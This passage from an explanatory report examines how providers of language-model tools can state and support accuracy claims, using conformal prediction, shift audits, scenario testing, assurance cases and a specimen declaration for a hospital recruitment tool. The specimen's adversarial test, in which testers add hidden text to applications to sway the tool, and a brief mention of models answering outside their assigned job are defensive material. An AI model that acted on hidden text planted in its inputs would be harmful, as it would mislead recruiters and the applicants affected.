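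Lee and Ren propose a promise that a provider can keep exactly, without assumptions about the population. Their method limits an average of the error rates in neighbourhoods of similar cases, using an average that gives large rates more weight, such as the root mean square. In the opening example, the error rate is 5% for nine tenths of applicants and 55% for the rest. The plain average is 10%, but the root mean square is √(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), or 18%, so a limit of 10% would rule this tool out. The same limit would allow an error rate of up to 32% for a tenth of applicants if the tool made no errors for everyone else. Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, so its usefulness for language models is unknown.

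### Groups the provider names in advance

The promise is much easier to keep if the provider lists the groups beforehand. The simplest approach is to calibrate each group separately. If 100 of the firm's 999 calibration applicants trained abroad, the firm can use those 100 to set a threshold for foreign-trained applicants and the other 899 to set one for everyone else. Each group then gets its own 90% guarantee, although with 100 cases actual coverage would vary by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another.

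Even with equal coverage, the tool is still less useful for foreign-trained applicants. It is no better at predicting their outcomes than before, so it can raise their coverage from 45% to 90% only by listing more possible outcomes per applicant. A recruiter might see "interview" for a German-trained nurse and "interview, reserve list or rejection" for one who trained in Manila.

Separate calibration also uses up cases quickly. Six occupations, three regions of training and two age bands make 36 combinations, averaging 28 calibration cases each. Any combination with fewer than nine cases can't support a 90% guarantee, so the tool would have to return all four outcomes for those applicants. Barber and colleagues avoid splitting cases into combinations by giving each case the most cautious threshold among the groups it belongs to. A foreign-trained nurse over fifty would get the highest of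 the thresholds for nurses, foreign-trained applicants and people over fifty. This works for overlapping groups but can make the sets larger than necessary.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès published a more economical method in 2023, which Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, extended to language models. It starts from another way of writing conditional coverage:

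E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 when the set contains the right answer and 0 when it doesn't, and f is a function that weights some inputs more than others. If the equation holds for every possible f, coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input, which no useful method can guarantee. The provider therefore chooses a limited family of functions. If f is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, the equation means that coverage among nurses is 1 − α.

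The method fits a formula for the threshold instead of a single value. For the screening tool, the formula could be a base value plus an adjustment for each occupation, region and age band, which takes about a dozen numbers instead of 36 separate thresholds. The fit minimizes a total penalty. With a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 per unit of distance for a calibration score above its threshold and 0.1 for one below it. Slightly raising the nurses' adjustment lowers the total at a rate of 0.9 for each nurse above the threshold and raises it at a rate of 0.1 for each nurse below it. These effects balance when one nurse in ten is above the threshold, and the same happens for every other group in the formula. To make the guarantee exact, the method includes the new case in the fit with a trial score and adds a small random element.

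The same equation implies that coverage stays at 1 − α after some changes in the population. If f is never negative, it can be used to reweight the old population into a new one, and the guarantee holds for the new one too. A firm that includes German-trained and foreign-trained applicants in its formula can therefore offer the same guarantee to a hospital where half the applicants trained abroad, even if only a tenth did in the calibration data. This assumes that the right outcome for a given application has the same probabilities in both places and that the mix of applications within each group is the same.

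### Biographies and medical answers

Cherian and colleagues tested this approach on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o split each biography into claims, and a language model checked the claims against passages from Wikipedia. The researchers then filtered out doubtful claims, aiming to leave at most three false ones. They allowed three because the available confidence scores were poor at separating true claims from false ones. If the filter had to leave no false claims and still keep most of the text, they could rarely promise even a 50% chance of success.

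They compared the standard filter of Mohri and Hashimoto with the conditional one over 200 trials, each with 5,890 calibration biographies and 2,500 test biographies. They divided the people into five groups by how often readers had viewed their pages in January 2023. The standard filter's success rate was substantially lower for obscure people, about whom the model had probably seen less text in training. The conditional filter came close to its target in every group, and it kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

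The conditional filter's formula was a smooth curve based on page views and did not include the five groups. The theory therefore guaranteed coverage only for weightings that such a curve can express. The good results in each group were observed in the experiment, not guaranteed by the theory. The success rates also depend on the language model that checked the claims, since no human marked all 8,516 biographies.

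In a second experiment, on medical questions, Cherian and colleagues let the promised probability vary, choosing it for each question so that at least 70% of the claims would usually survive. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the standard filter had to remove almost all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer to guarantee a 90% chance of no false claims. The new method kept nearly all of it, with a stated chance of 63%. Across the test questions, the stated chances ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims. The researchers also trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones, which raised the average share of claims kept at a fixed 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%.

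A hospital could learn more from a separate figure beside each summary than from one figure in the instructions. The separate figures would show a recruiter which summaries most need checking, but a 63% chance that a summary contains no false claims would be too low to justify leaving any of them unchecked.

### When the population changes

The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès works only for changes the provider has planned for. Statisticians have developed three other ways to deal with a new population, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first two are difficult to use with text.

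Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration score by the same ratio that corrects a test score for a new mix of cases, and it likewise assumes that only the inputs have changed. Suppose again that unusual applications make up 10% of 1,000 calibration cases but half of the hospital's applications. Unusual cases then get a weight of 5 and the rest about 0.56, which reduces the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², to 360. If the new case's own weight exceeds 10% of the total weight, a 90% guarantee requires the tool to return every possible outcome.

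The ratio is easy to calculate for two named kinds of application but hard for free text, because almost every document is unique and a program has to estimate how likely it is in each population. Lin and colleagues consider this estimation infeasible for raw prompts.

Non-exchangeable conformal prediction, which Barber and others published in 2023, doesn't need the ratio. The provider gives more weight to calibration cases that seem similar to the new one, and the guarantee weakens as the populations become less alike. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. If the cases are independent, the coverage lost is at most twice the weighted average distance, so an average distance of five percentage points would reduce a 90% guarantee to 80%. But nobody can estimate this distance without knowing the right answers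 in the new population, so a provider can't calculate the figure it would have to declare.

Adaptive conformal inference, a method Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold as right answers come in. After case t, it updates the error rate α_t that it uses to set the threshold:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each step. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. The average error rate after T cases is within about 91/T of 10%, no matter how the population changes. That is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

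The method requires the right answer soon after each prediction, so it suits a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand better than a recruitment tool, where recruiters would have to judge each application independently to supply that answer. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A tool that returned all four outcomes for nine applicants and none for the tenth would meet it, and so would one that was wrong about every foreign-trained applicant but right often enough about the others.

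Lin and colleagues combine ideas from the first two methods. A program converts each prompt into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell calibration prompts from prompts in the new population. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a calibration prompt an 80% chance of being new, that prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts, to avoid returning every answer when the new prompt looks very unusual.

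They tested the new method on six-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. The target was 90% coverage. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. The new method raised every model's median coverage and improved most where the standard method had done worst, but its answer sets were moderately larger.

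The hospital could use this method by giving the firm a batch of past applications without the decisions. That is much easier than having recruiters judge them, but the method would miss a change in what counts as a suitable applicant. Its formal guarantee still depends on a distance that nobody can measure, so the firm could report better coverage in tests but could not promise 90% at the hospital.

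### The same questions at a different setting

Calibration can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two settings that companies often change after calibration. One is temperature, which controls how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The other is numerical precision, the number of digits used to store each of the model's parameters, which companies often reduce to save memory.

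Changing the temperature can affect coverage. The earlier applicant had probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, and the tool returned "interview or reserve list" because its cut-off is 15%. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling them to add up to 100%. Interview rises to 92% and the reserve list falls to 7%, below the cut-off, so the tool returns only "interview". The set has shrunk without any new information about the applicant, so it is more likely to miss the right outcome.

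The audit covered eight small models and four sets of questions with fixed answers. It used three levels of precision and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2, for 12 combinations in all. Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. They set the threshold under that combination and then under each of the other 11, always with a 90% target. The table shows coverage for three of the question sets, averaged over the eight models.

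| Questions | Same settings | Average of 11 other settings | Worst of 11 other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth set, phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models fell below the target under their worst mismatch. A mismatch can also raise coverage. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under other settings ranged from 79.5% to 94.6% across models. A provider therefore can't correct for a changed setting by subtracting a standard amount.

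Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the temperature or the precision is enough to cause the problem. Their evidence for precision alone is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the comparisons meant to separate the two still average over thresholds from settings that differ in both. The temperatures also cover a wide range, and a firm that controls its own settings has no reason to calibrate at a temperature of 2 and sell a model that runs at 0.5.

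They also tried setting one threshold from calibration data pooled across all 12 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, coverage was then only 68.6% at the low-temperature setting. Pooling guarantees 90% on average over the mix of settings, so coverage can fall below 90% at one setting, just as a marginal guarantee can fall short for one group of applicants. Using the highest of the 12 separate thresholds brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case, but made the answer sets larger. A firm could do the same if it knew every setting its model might run at, but one that rents a hosted model may not know the precision its supplier uses.

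## What can a claim limited to named scenarios support?

The firm can describe the situations in which it has tested the screening tool and give a result for each, instead of giving one figure for every application the tool might process. "When nurses who trained in Germany apply, 1% of the tool's summaries misstate a qualification" is a scenario-based claim. The firm has to name the situations in advance, as it would for a conformal guarantee covering named groups, but the evidence is an ordinary count of errors. The claim doesn't cover other applications, so its value to the hospital depends on how many of those the hospital receives.

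### Why carmakers describe conditions instead of counting miles

Makers of driverless cars turned to claims limited to named scenarios because they could not drive far enough to prove a single safety figure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

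That is the minimum, because it assumes the fleet has no fatal crashes. If it had some, estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for them.

The cars would also have to stay the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with the RAND conclusion but points out that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A carmaker that updates its software every month would have to argue that miles driven with earlier versions still count as evidence for the current one.

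Regulators approve automated driving for an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as dry motorways at up to 60 km/h. The maker tests scenarios within that domain, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers turn a scenario's description into ranges of speeds and positions, and then into tests with exact values. Engineers can concentrate on dangerous moments that are rare in ordinary driving.

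The EU's rules for automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), limit the car to 30 km/h and list the test scenarios. In one, testers take the smallest road user the system can detect and place it in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once the way is clear.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require much more than scenario tests. Under the proposed Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document their evidence in a safety case, and report problems after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous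 Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the earlier draft, adds that auditors would check the management system periodically. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical threshold for performance.

Each country decides how to bring the Global Technical Regulation into its own law. A companion text on vehicle approval, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. Its guidance document was still under revision in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

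### Building the claim for a language model

The firm can draw up its list of situations from hazards, which are ways the tool could do harm (such as overlooking a nurse's lapsed licence), and from usage records, which show what the hospital receives every week. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why a search for faults cannot replace the records. A hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years together add 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes one every five years adds 0.2, so a tester who finds and fixes the hundred helps users less than one who fixes the single fault.

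Next the firm defines an error and draws real cases at random within each situation. Suppose it counts a summary as wrong if the summary misstates a qualification, and tests the model on 400 of the hospital's past applications in each of four situations.

| Situation | Share of applications | Wrong summaries | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses trained in Germany | 50% | 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.5% |
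| Nurses trained abroad | 20% | 20 of 400 | 5% | 1.0% |
| Porters | 20% | 4 of 400 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Radiographers | 5% | 16 of 400 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Everyone else | 5% | not tested | unknown | unknown |

The separate rows are the most useful part for the hospital. Nurses who trained abroad send a fifth of the applications, but their summaries contain more than half of the known errors, so recruiters should check those summaries first.

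If the hospital also wants an overall error rate, the firm weights each situation's error rate by its share of use and adds the results, as Zhao and colleagues do for driving. The sum is 1.9% of all applications, or 2% of those in the four situations. Pooling the tests would give 2.75%, because radiographers account for a quarter of the tests but only a twentieth of the applications.

The shares have to come from real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) bases them on benchmark dataset sizes to demonstrate its method, but warns that such substitutes do not suit real deployments. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates each share from a usage log as a range that narrows as the log grows, and carries the remaining uncertainty into the final claim.

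Testing by situation can find more or fewer faults than testing a random sample of ordinary use, depending on how common the faulty situations are. Suppose a fault affects one of 20 situations, and the firm can run 1,000 tests. Dividing them equally gives that situation 50 tests. A random sample would include it about 10 times if it makes up 1% of use, and about 300 times if it makes up 30%. Zhao and colleagues show with a similar model that neither approach is better in general.

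The firm should also decide beforehand what result would be good enough. In Zhao's invented example, a company has a customer-support service that gives billing advice. It will accept a version only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, so the company does not accept the version, although the true rate may well be low enough. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, those figures would imply a test of about 400 conversations, and the version would pass with about 1,000 conversations and the same estimated rate.

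### How much the untested cases matter

The hospital doesn't know how the tool handles the remaining 5% of its applications. If all those summaries are right, the total error rate is 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9%. If they are all wrong, it is 1.9% + 5%, or 6.9%. More generally, if the tested situations make up a share c of use and have an error rate e, the total error rate lies between ce and ce + (1 − c).

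Most of that range comes from the missing coverage. Even a perfect score in all four situations would leave an upper limit of 5%. At the same error rate of 2%, the firm would have to cover 99% of applications to promise that at most 3% of all summaries are wrong.

The inputs are estimates too. The sampling error on the 1.9% is about 0.7 points. If the 5% comes from a log of 400 applications, the true share could be about 7%, which raises the upper limit on the total to nearly 10%.

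A small random sample of the leftover applications would help far more than further tests of German-trained nurses. If the firm checked 60 of them and found no errors, it could put their error rate below about 5%. They would then add at most 0.25 percentage points to the overall error rate instead of 5.

### Failure modes in clinical summaries

Engineers have an established method for listing hazards, called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. A panel lists the ways a product can fail, then rates each for how often it happens, how much harm it does and how easily someone would notice it in time. Researchers have rarely examined AI-written medical summaries this way. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

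*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to hospital discharge summaries. Eight experts from several disciplines listed 14 failure modes, drawn from the literature and their own discussions, and set a five-point scale for each of the three ratings. An open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, then wrote 36 summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers marked the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds, reaching moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on their severity and detectability. The reviewers found the method easy to use, giving it an average usability score of 79 out of 100.

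That is good evidence that clinicians can apply the list in much the same way, at least after some practice. It is not enough to establish how often each failure happens, because the 36 summaries came from one model and only four patients. A provider could adopt the list and test each failure mode on hundreds of patients.

Engineers often multiply the ratings for frequency, severity and detectability into one score, which can give very different failures the same rank. A harmless slip in nearly every summary might score 5, 1 and 2, and a rare but deadly mistake might score 1, 5 and 2. Both products are 10, so a buyer would learn more from the severity rating alone.

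Results for narrow situations can reveal problems that an average hides. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested whether plain-language summaries still reflected the original report after testers substituted particular terms. GPT-5-mini failed on 21.2% of descriptive terms overall, but on 24 of 46 cases (52%) involving the word "suspicious", which radiologists may use to raise the possibility of cancer. The margin of error on the 52% is about 14 points, so even the low end is well above the overall rate.

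The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often patients receive a misleading summary. The rates also depend on who marks the summaries. Two radiologists who judged whether summaries were faithful to the reports had an agreement score of only 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

### Holding the evidence together

The table of error rates does not show why the hospital should trust it, but an assurance case can. An assurance case is a structured argument from the evidence to a claim, with its assumptions stated. When the claim is that something is acceptably safe, engineers call the argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others later adopted them.

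The firm's main claim might be that version 3 of its tool misstates a qualification in at most 3% of summaries in the four situations at this hospital. That claim depends on several smaller ones: that the tested applications resemble those the hospital now receives, that the people marking the summaries notice misstated qualifications, and that applications outside the four situations do not reach the tool. Each of these needs its own evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and similar systems, recommends also stating which changes would require a new assessment. It warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on one another. For example, if the same language model marked all 1,600 summaries and consistently missed one kind of error, all four measured error rates could be too low.

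AI developers have begun to adopt the format. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add to the risk of cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues find that the template presents evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without the argument that should connect them. A model may fail a set of hacking tests because it lacks the skill or because the tests were badly designed, and the argument has to rule out bad test design.

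More broadly, they complain that such cases mostly begin when the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because test planes haven't crashed. Safety engineers call a case written to justify a decision already made "paper safety".

Feakins and colleagues discuss another critic, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts part of the criticism. It describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer is looking for reasons to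 believe its own system is safe. It recommends searching systematically for "defeaters", facts that would undermine a step in the argument. One example is that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure.

The remedy seems right, but who does the searching matters a great deal. The software firm has little incentive to look hard for reasons to doubt a claim it wants to print. The hospital's own recruiters would probably find more of them.

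### Where the claim can mislead

Nobody can test a situation they haven't thought of. Zhao and colleagues add that even testing every situation on a list leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures what someone has tested, not how often the system fails in use. Random samples and usage shares help measure how often it fails. Testers can also use the log to estimate how often new kinds of application will appear. If 12 of 400 logged applications are each the only one of their kind, then about 12/400, or 3%, of future applications will be of kinds missing from the log. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. New kinds that recruiters report after the sale can then be added to the list.

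The firm also chooses the list, and can improve its figure by leaving out situations the tool handles badly. Without foreign-trained nurses, the error rate in the remaining situations falls from 2% to 1.2%, but the untested share rises from 5% to 25%, and the upper limit on the total error rate rises from 6.9% to 25.9%. A buyer who sees the coverage next to the error rate will notice the omission. Under the valet-parking rules, the manufacturer also selects the relevant scenarios from the legal list, but the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios from within the domain. The AI Act has no comparable list for recruitment tools, so a hospital would have to ask for its own scenarios in the contract.

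Language use is harder to divide into situations than driving in a car park. GlobalAutoRegs reports that even for vehicles, the first UN texts left out a standard vocabulary for describing domains. With language models, two requests that mean the same thing can get answers of very different quality. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. A single test case per situation would therefore prove very little. Zhao proposes measuring how often the system succeeds across the wordings real users give the same request. The firm's random samples of 400 real applications already include much of that variety.

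The problem returns if the firm has too few real applications and asks a language model to write more. Zhao and colleagues suggest a check for simulated driving that would work here too. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require a 95% probability that the underlying rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails. Passing would not prove that the simulator is faithful, because a small real sample can miss rare failures and similar overall rates can hide different kinds of failure. The firm would need a separate security argument to cover applicants who word their CVs to fool the tool, as Zhao notes.

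A claim about a domain protects nobody if the system keeps operating outside that domain. The EU rules require a parking system to go straight to a safe state when it detects that it is damaged or being misused, but a language model tends to answer whatever it receives. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested how well 20 open-weight models kept to an assigned job. The best scored 80%, and Llama-3 scored 24%. Adding reminders to the prompt made the tested models substantially better at refusing requests outside their job, and newer models may do better.

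The firm can use ordinary software, rather than the model, to send applications outside the four situations to a recruiter, because the application form records each applicant's occupation and place of training. If the software caught four fifths of those applications, recruiters would handle 4% of the total and 1% would still go to the model. Between 1.9% and 2.9% of all applications would then get wrong summaries, instead of up to 6.9%. The software would miss any difference the form doesn't record, such as a new kind of licence certificate that none of the tests included.

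## What must accompany a figure for a deployer to rely on it?

A scenario-based claim with four error rates, usage shares and a supporting argument is much more informative than "92% accurate", but harder to use. A hospital manager can quickly compare two percentages and remember them later. An authority can hold a seller to one number, and anyone with access to the test can measure it again. These advantages depend on every seller using the same test, as carmakers do for fuel consumption because the law requires it.

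### The official fuel figure

The official fuel consumption and CO₂ emissions figures for every new petrol or diesel car in the EU come from a laboratory test called the WLTP. All cars follow the same protocol, so buyers can compare two models even if the test doesn't match how anyone drives. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records the fuel they use and the distance they travel. The European Commission compares these records with the official values to calculate a "real-world gap", according to the European Environment Agency. Carmakers collect the data wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and national inspectors read it during roadworthiness tests.

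According to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), petrol cars registered in 2021 used 7.89 litres per 100 km on the road and 6.38 in the test, a gap of 23.7%, while the gap for diesel cars was 18.1%. The gap had grown to around 40% by 2017 under the previous laboratory test, so the new test roughly halved it. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) applies a slightly different calculation to the same monitoring data and finds that the gap for petrol and diesel cars rose from 18% for 2021 registrations to 19% for 2023.

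In the Commission's data, petrol cars used on average 10% to 32% more fuel than their official figures, depending on the manufacturer. Because the gap varies, the official figures can rank cars wrongly, which a uniform gap of a fifth would not cause. A car with an official figure of 6.0 litres and a 32% gap uses 7.9 litres on the road, while one with an official figure of 6.5 litres and a 10% gap uses about 7.2. Small differences between official figures are therefore a weak guide to which car uses less fuel, though large ones are still useful. Some of the variation may come from who drives which make, and the final data covered only 7% of the cars registered that year.

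A plug-in hybrid's single official CO₂ figure has to cover two kinds of use. The car runs on its battery for the first few dozen kilometres and on petrol or diesel after that, so the figure depends on an assumed share of battery driving, called the utility factor. LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams of CO₂ per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams per kilometre if the utility factor is set at 75%, and 120 grams if it is set at 25%.

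The European Environment Agency (2026) published its newest dataset on 3 September. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group T&E. Drivers charge these cars much less than the rules assume. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), which analysed 7.7 million cars, also found that plug-in hybrids' emissions differed mainly because of their share of electric driving.

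A general-purpose model has the same problem with many more kinds of use, and whoever chooses the assumed mix of uses largely determines the figure. That choice can become political. The EU had planned to bring the utility factor closer to real driving in two steps, but T&E reports that carmakers are lobbying against the second. According to LeRaffl, the Commission proposed on 28 November 2026 to keep the old assumption until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, with a vote due on 8 December.

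### What AI lacks

The most important difference is that a fuel meter automatically measures the same quantity as the official figure, without human judgment. The screening tool can log every recommendation it makes, but someone still has to decide whether each one was right.

AI also has no common test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standards to set out procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. A developer can replace a language model overnight, whereas a car's engine stays the same after approval.

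No agency collects results from different AI providers' customers. For cars, the European Environment Agency links the road data to the laboratory data, and the Commission publishes the gap between them for each manufacturer. Voluntary reports would be a poor substitute. Díaz and colleagues also examined data from a German website where drivers log their own fuel use, and found a gap of only 11% to 12%. Hospitals that volunteer results for a screening tool may be just as unrepresentative.

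Finally, national authorities must test cars already on the road to verify their official CO₂ values. If they find a deviation, the European Commission explains, they must ensure that the certificates stating those values are corrected. The AI Act also has market surveillance authorities, but without a fixed test they would first have to argue about how to measure the declared accuracy.

### Proposals for declarations

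Until such a test exists, an AI provider has to describe its own test along with the result. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It lists what the model is and isn't meant to be used for, and reports results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests building the instructions for use on model cards. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Schnurr would add the known risks, the circumstances that reduce performance, and an explanation of how the rest of the product changes the model's output. Each field of use would have its own agreed metrics, test procedures and perhaps test sets, which would make figures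 for different models easier to compare, though not as easy as figures for cars.

Schnurr also proposes that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task, or as the existing technology if that is better than humans. A provider could go below this minimum only by showing that the system's benefits outweigh the added risk. Even without legal force, the comparison with humans is useful for the screening tool, because a reader can't tell whether 92% agreement with recruiters is high without knowing how often recruiters agree with one another.

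Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of an Italian bank to break the Act's requirements for recruitment tools into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. Several of the questions go beyond whether the instructions contain an accuracy level. One is whether the instructions explain any problems in defining the metrics. Others cover what a deployer should do when accuracy drops, how much work that involves, and whether the provider has checked with a deployer that the advice is workable. The instructions should also address CVs from groups the provider never tested, and the provider needs a way to update the instructions when unforeseen problems appear.

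A provider that rents its language model may be unable to answer some of these questions, because it receives only part of the documentation that the model's developer prepares for the authorities. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested whether the toolkit helps.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn a declaration into a test that software runs before each release. For robustness, the system must withstand at least this share of a fixed set of attacks:

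T = max(F, B − δ)

Here B is the share the provider declared, δ is the largest drop it tolerates, and F is a minimum for the field. With a declared share of 95%, a tolerated drop of three points and a minimum of 90%, the system has to withstand 92%. If the provider had declared 91%, subtracting the drop would give 88%, so the 90% minimum would apply.

The software records all three inputs and their sources, so an auditor can dispute them. But a provider that declares lower performance gets an easier test, down to the minimum, F. The choice of F therefore matters a lot. Paul and Nandy would take it from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard, but a general benchmark may have little to do with attacks on a recruitment tool.

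The check also doesn't allow for chance when it compares the measured rate with the threshold. Paul and Nandy used 200 attacks on one chatbot. With that many attacks and a 90% threshold, a system that withstands 92% of such attacks in the long run would fail about one time in eight, and one that withstands 88% would pass about one time in five.

### A specimen declaration

The table shows what the software firm could give the hospital after testing its tool on hospital applications. All details and results are invented for illustration. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

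| Item | Illustrative declaration |
|---|---|
| Task and unit | For each application, recommends interview or rejection for posts as a nurse, porter or radiographer at a German hospital. A recruiter decides. |
| Metric | Agreement: share of applications on which the tool matches a panel of three recruiters who did not see its recommendation. Recall: share of the applicants the panel would interview that the tool recommends. |
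| Result | Agreement 90% (88% to 92%). Recall 85% (81% to 89%). Recruiters outside the panel, working alone, matched it on 85% of applications. |
| Population and date | 1,200 applications, each from a different vacancy, received by 40 hospitals from January to June 2026. Tested in September 2026. |
| Version and settings | Tool version 3.2, language model version of 4 May 2026, temperature 0. A second run changed 3% of recommendations. |
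| Results by group | Trained in Germany (900 applications): agreement 92%, recall 88% (83% to 92%). Trained abroad (300): agreement 84%, recall 75% (64% to 86%). |
| Attacker and attempts | Five testers who knew the language model reworded 200 rejected applications or added hidden text, with the facts unchanged and up to ten attempts each. The tool recommended 24 of them (12%). |
| Excluded uses | Other occupations, applications in languages other than German or English, and rejecting anybody whose application no recruiter has read. |
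| Withdrawal | We withdraw these figures for a hospital if an audit of 300 random applications finds fewer than 262 agreements with a panel, and for all customers if the language model changes before we repeat the test. |

Stating the unit, here the individual applicant, keeps a buyer from reading 90% as the share of correct shortlists. If errors were independent, a tool that matched the panel on 90% of applicants would match it on all 20 applicants for a vacancy only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

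The definition of the metric rules out a different misreading, that 90% of the recommended applicants turn out to be good employees, because the panel judged only whom to interview. Like the agreement between Texas and Pieces Technologies, it requires the seller to explain what its number means. Recall is there because the panel would have interviewed only 300 of the 1,200 applicants, so a tool that rejected everybody would still agree with the panel on 75% of them.

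The intervals make the hospital less likely to choose this tool over a rival's because of a one-point difference. The recruiters' own 85% gives a manager something to compare the tool's result with. Without it, the manager might reject a tool that matches the panel more often than the hospital's staff would.

The line about population would have shown Workado's customers that the 98% was measured on academic writing. The date matters because applicants may have changed how they write since June 2026. Recording the version keeps the firm from applying an old result to a new language model. The second run shows recruiters that a few recommendations depend on chance.

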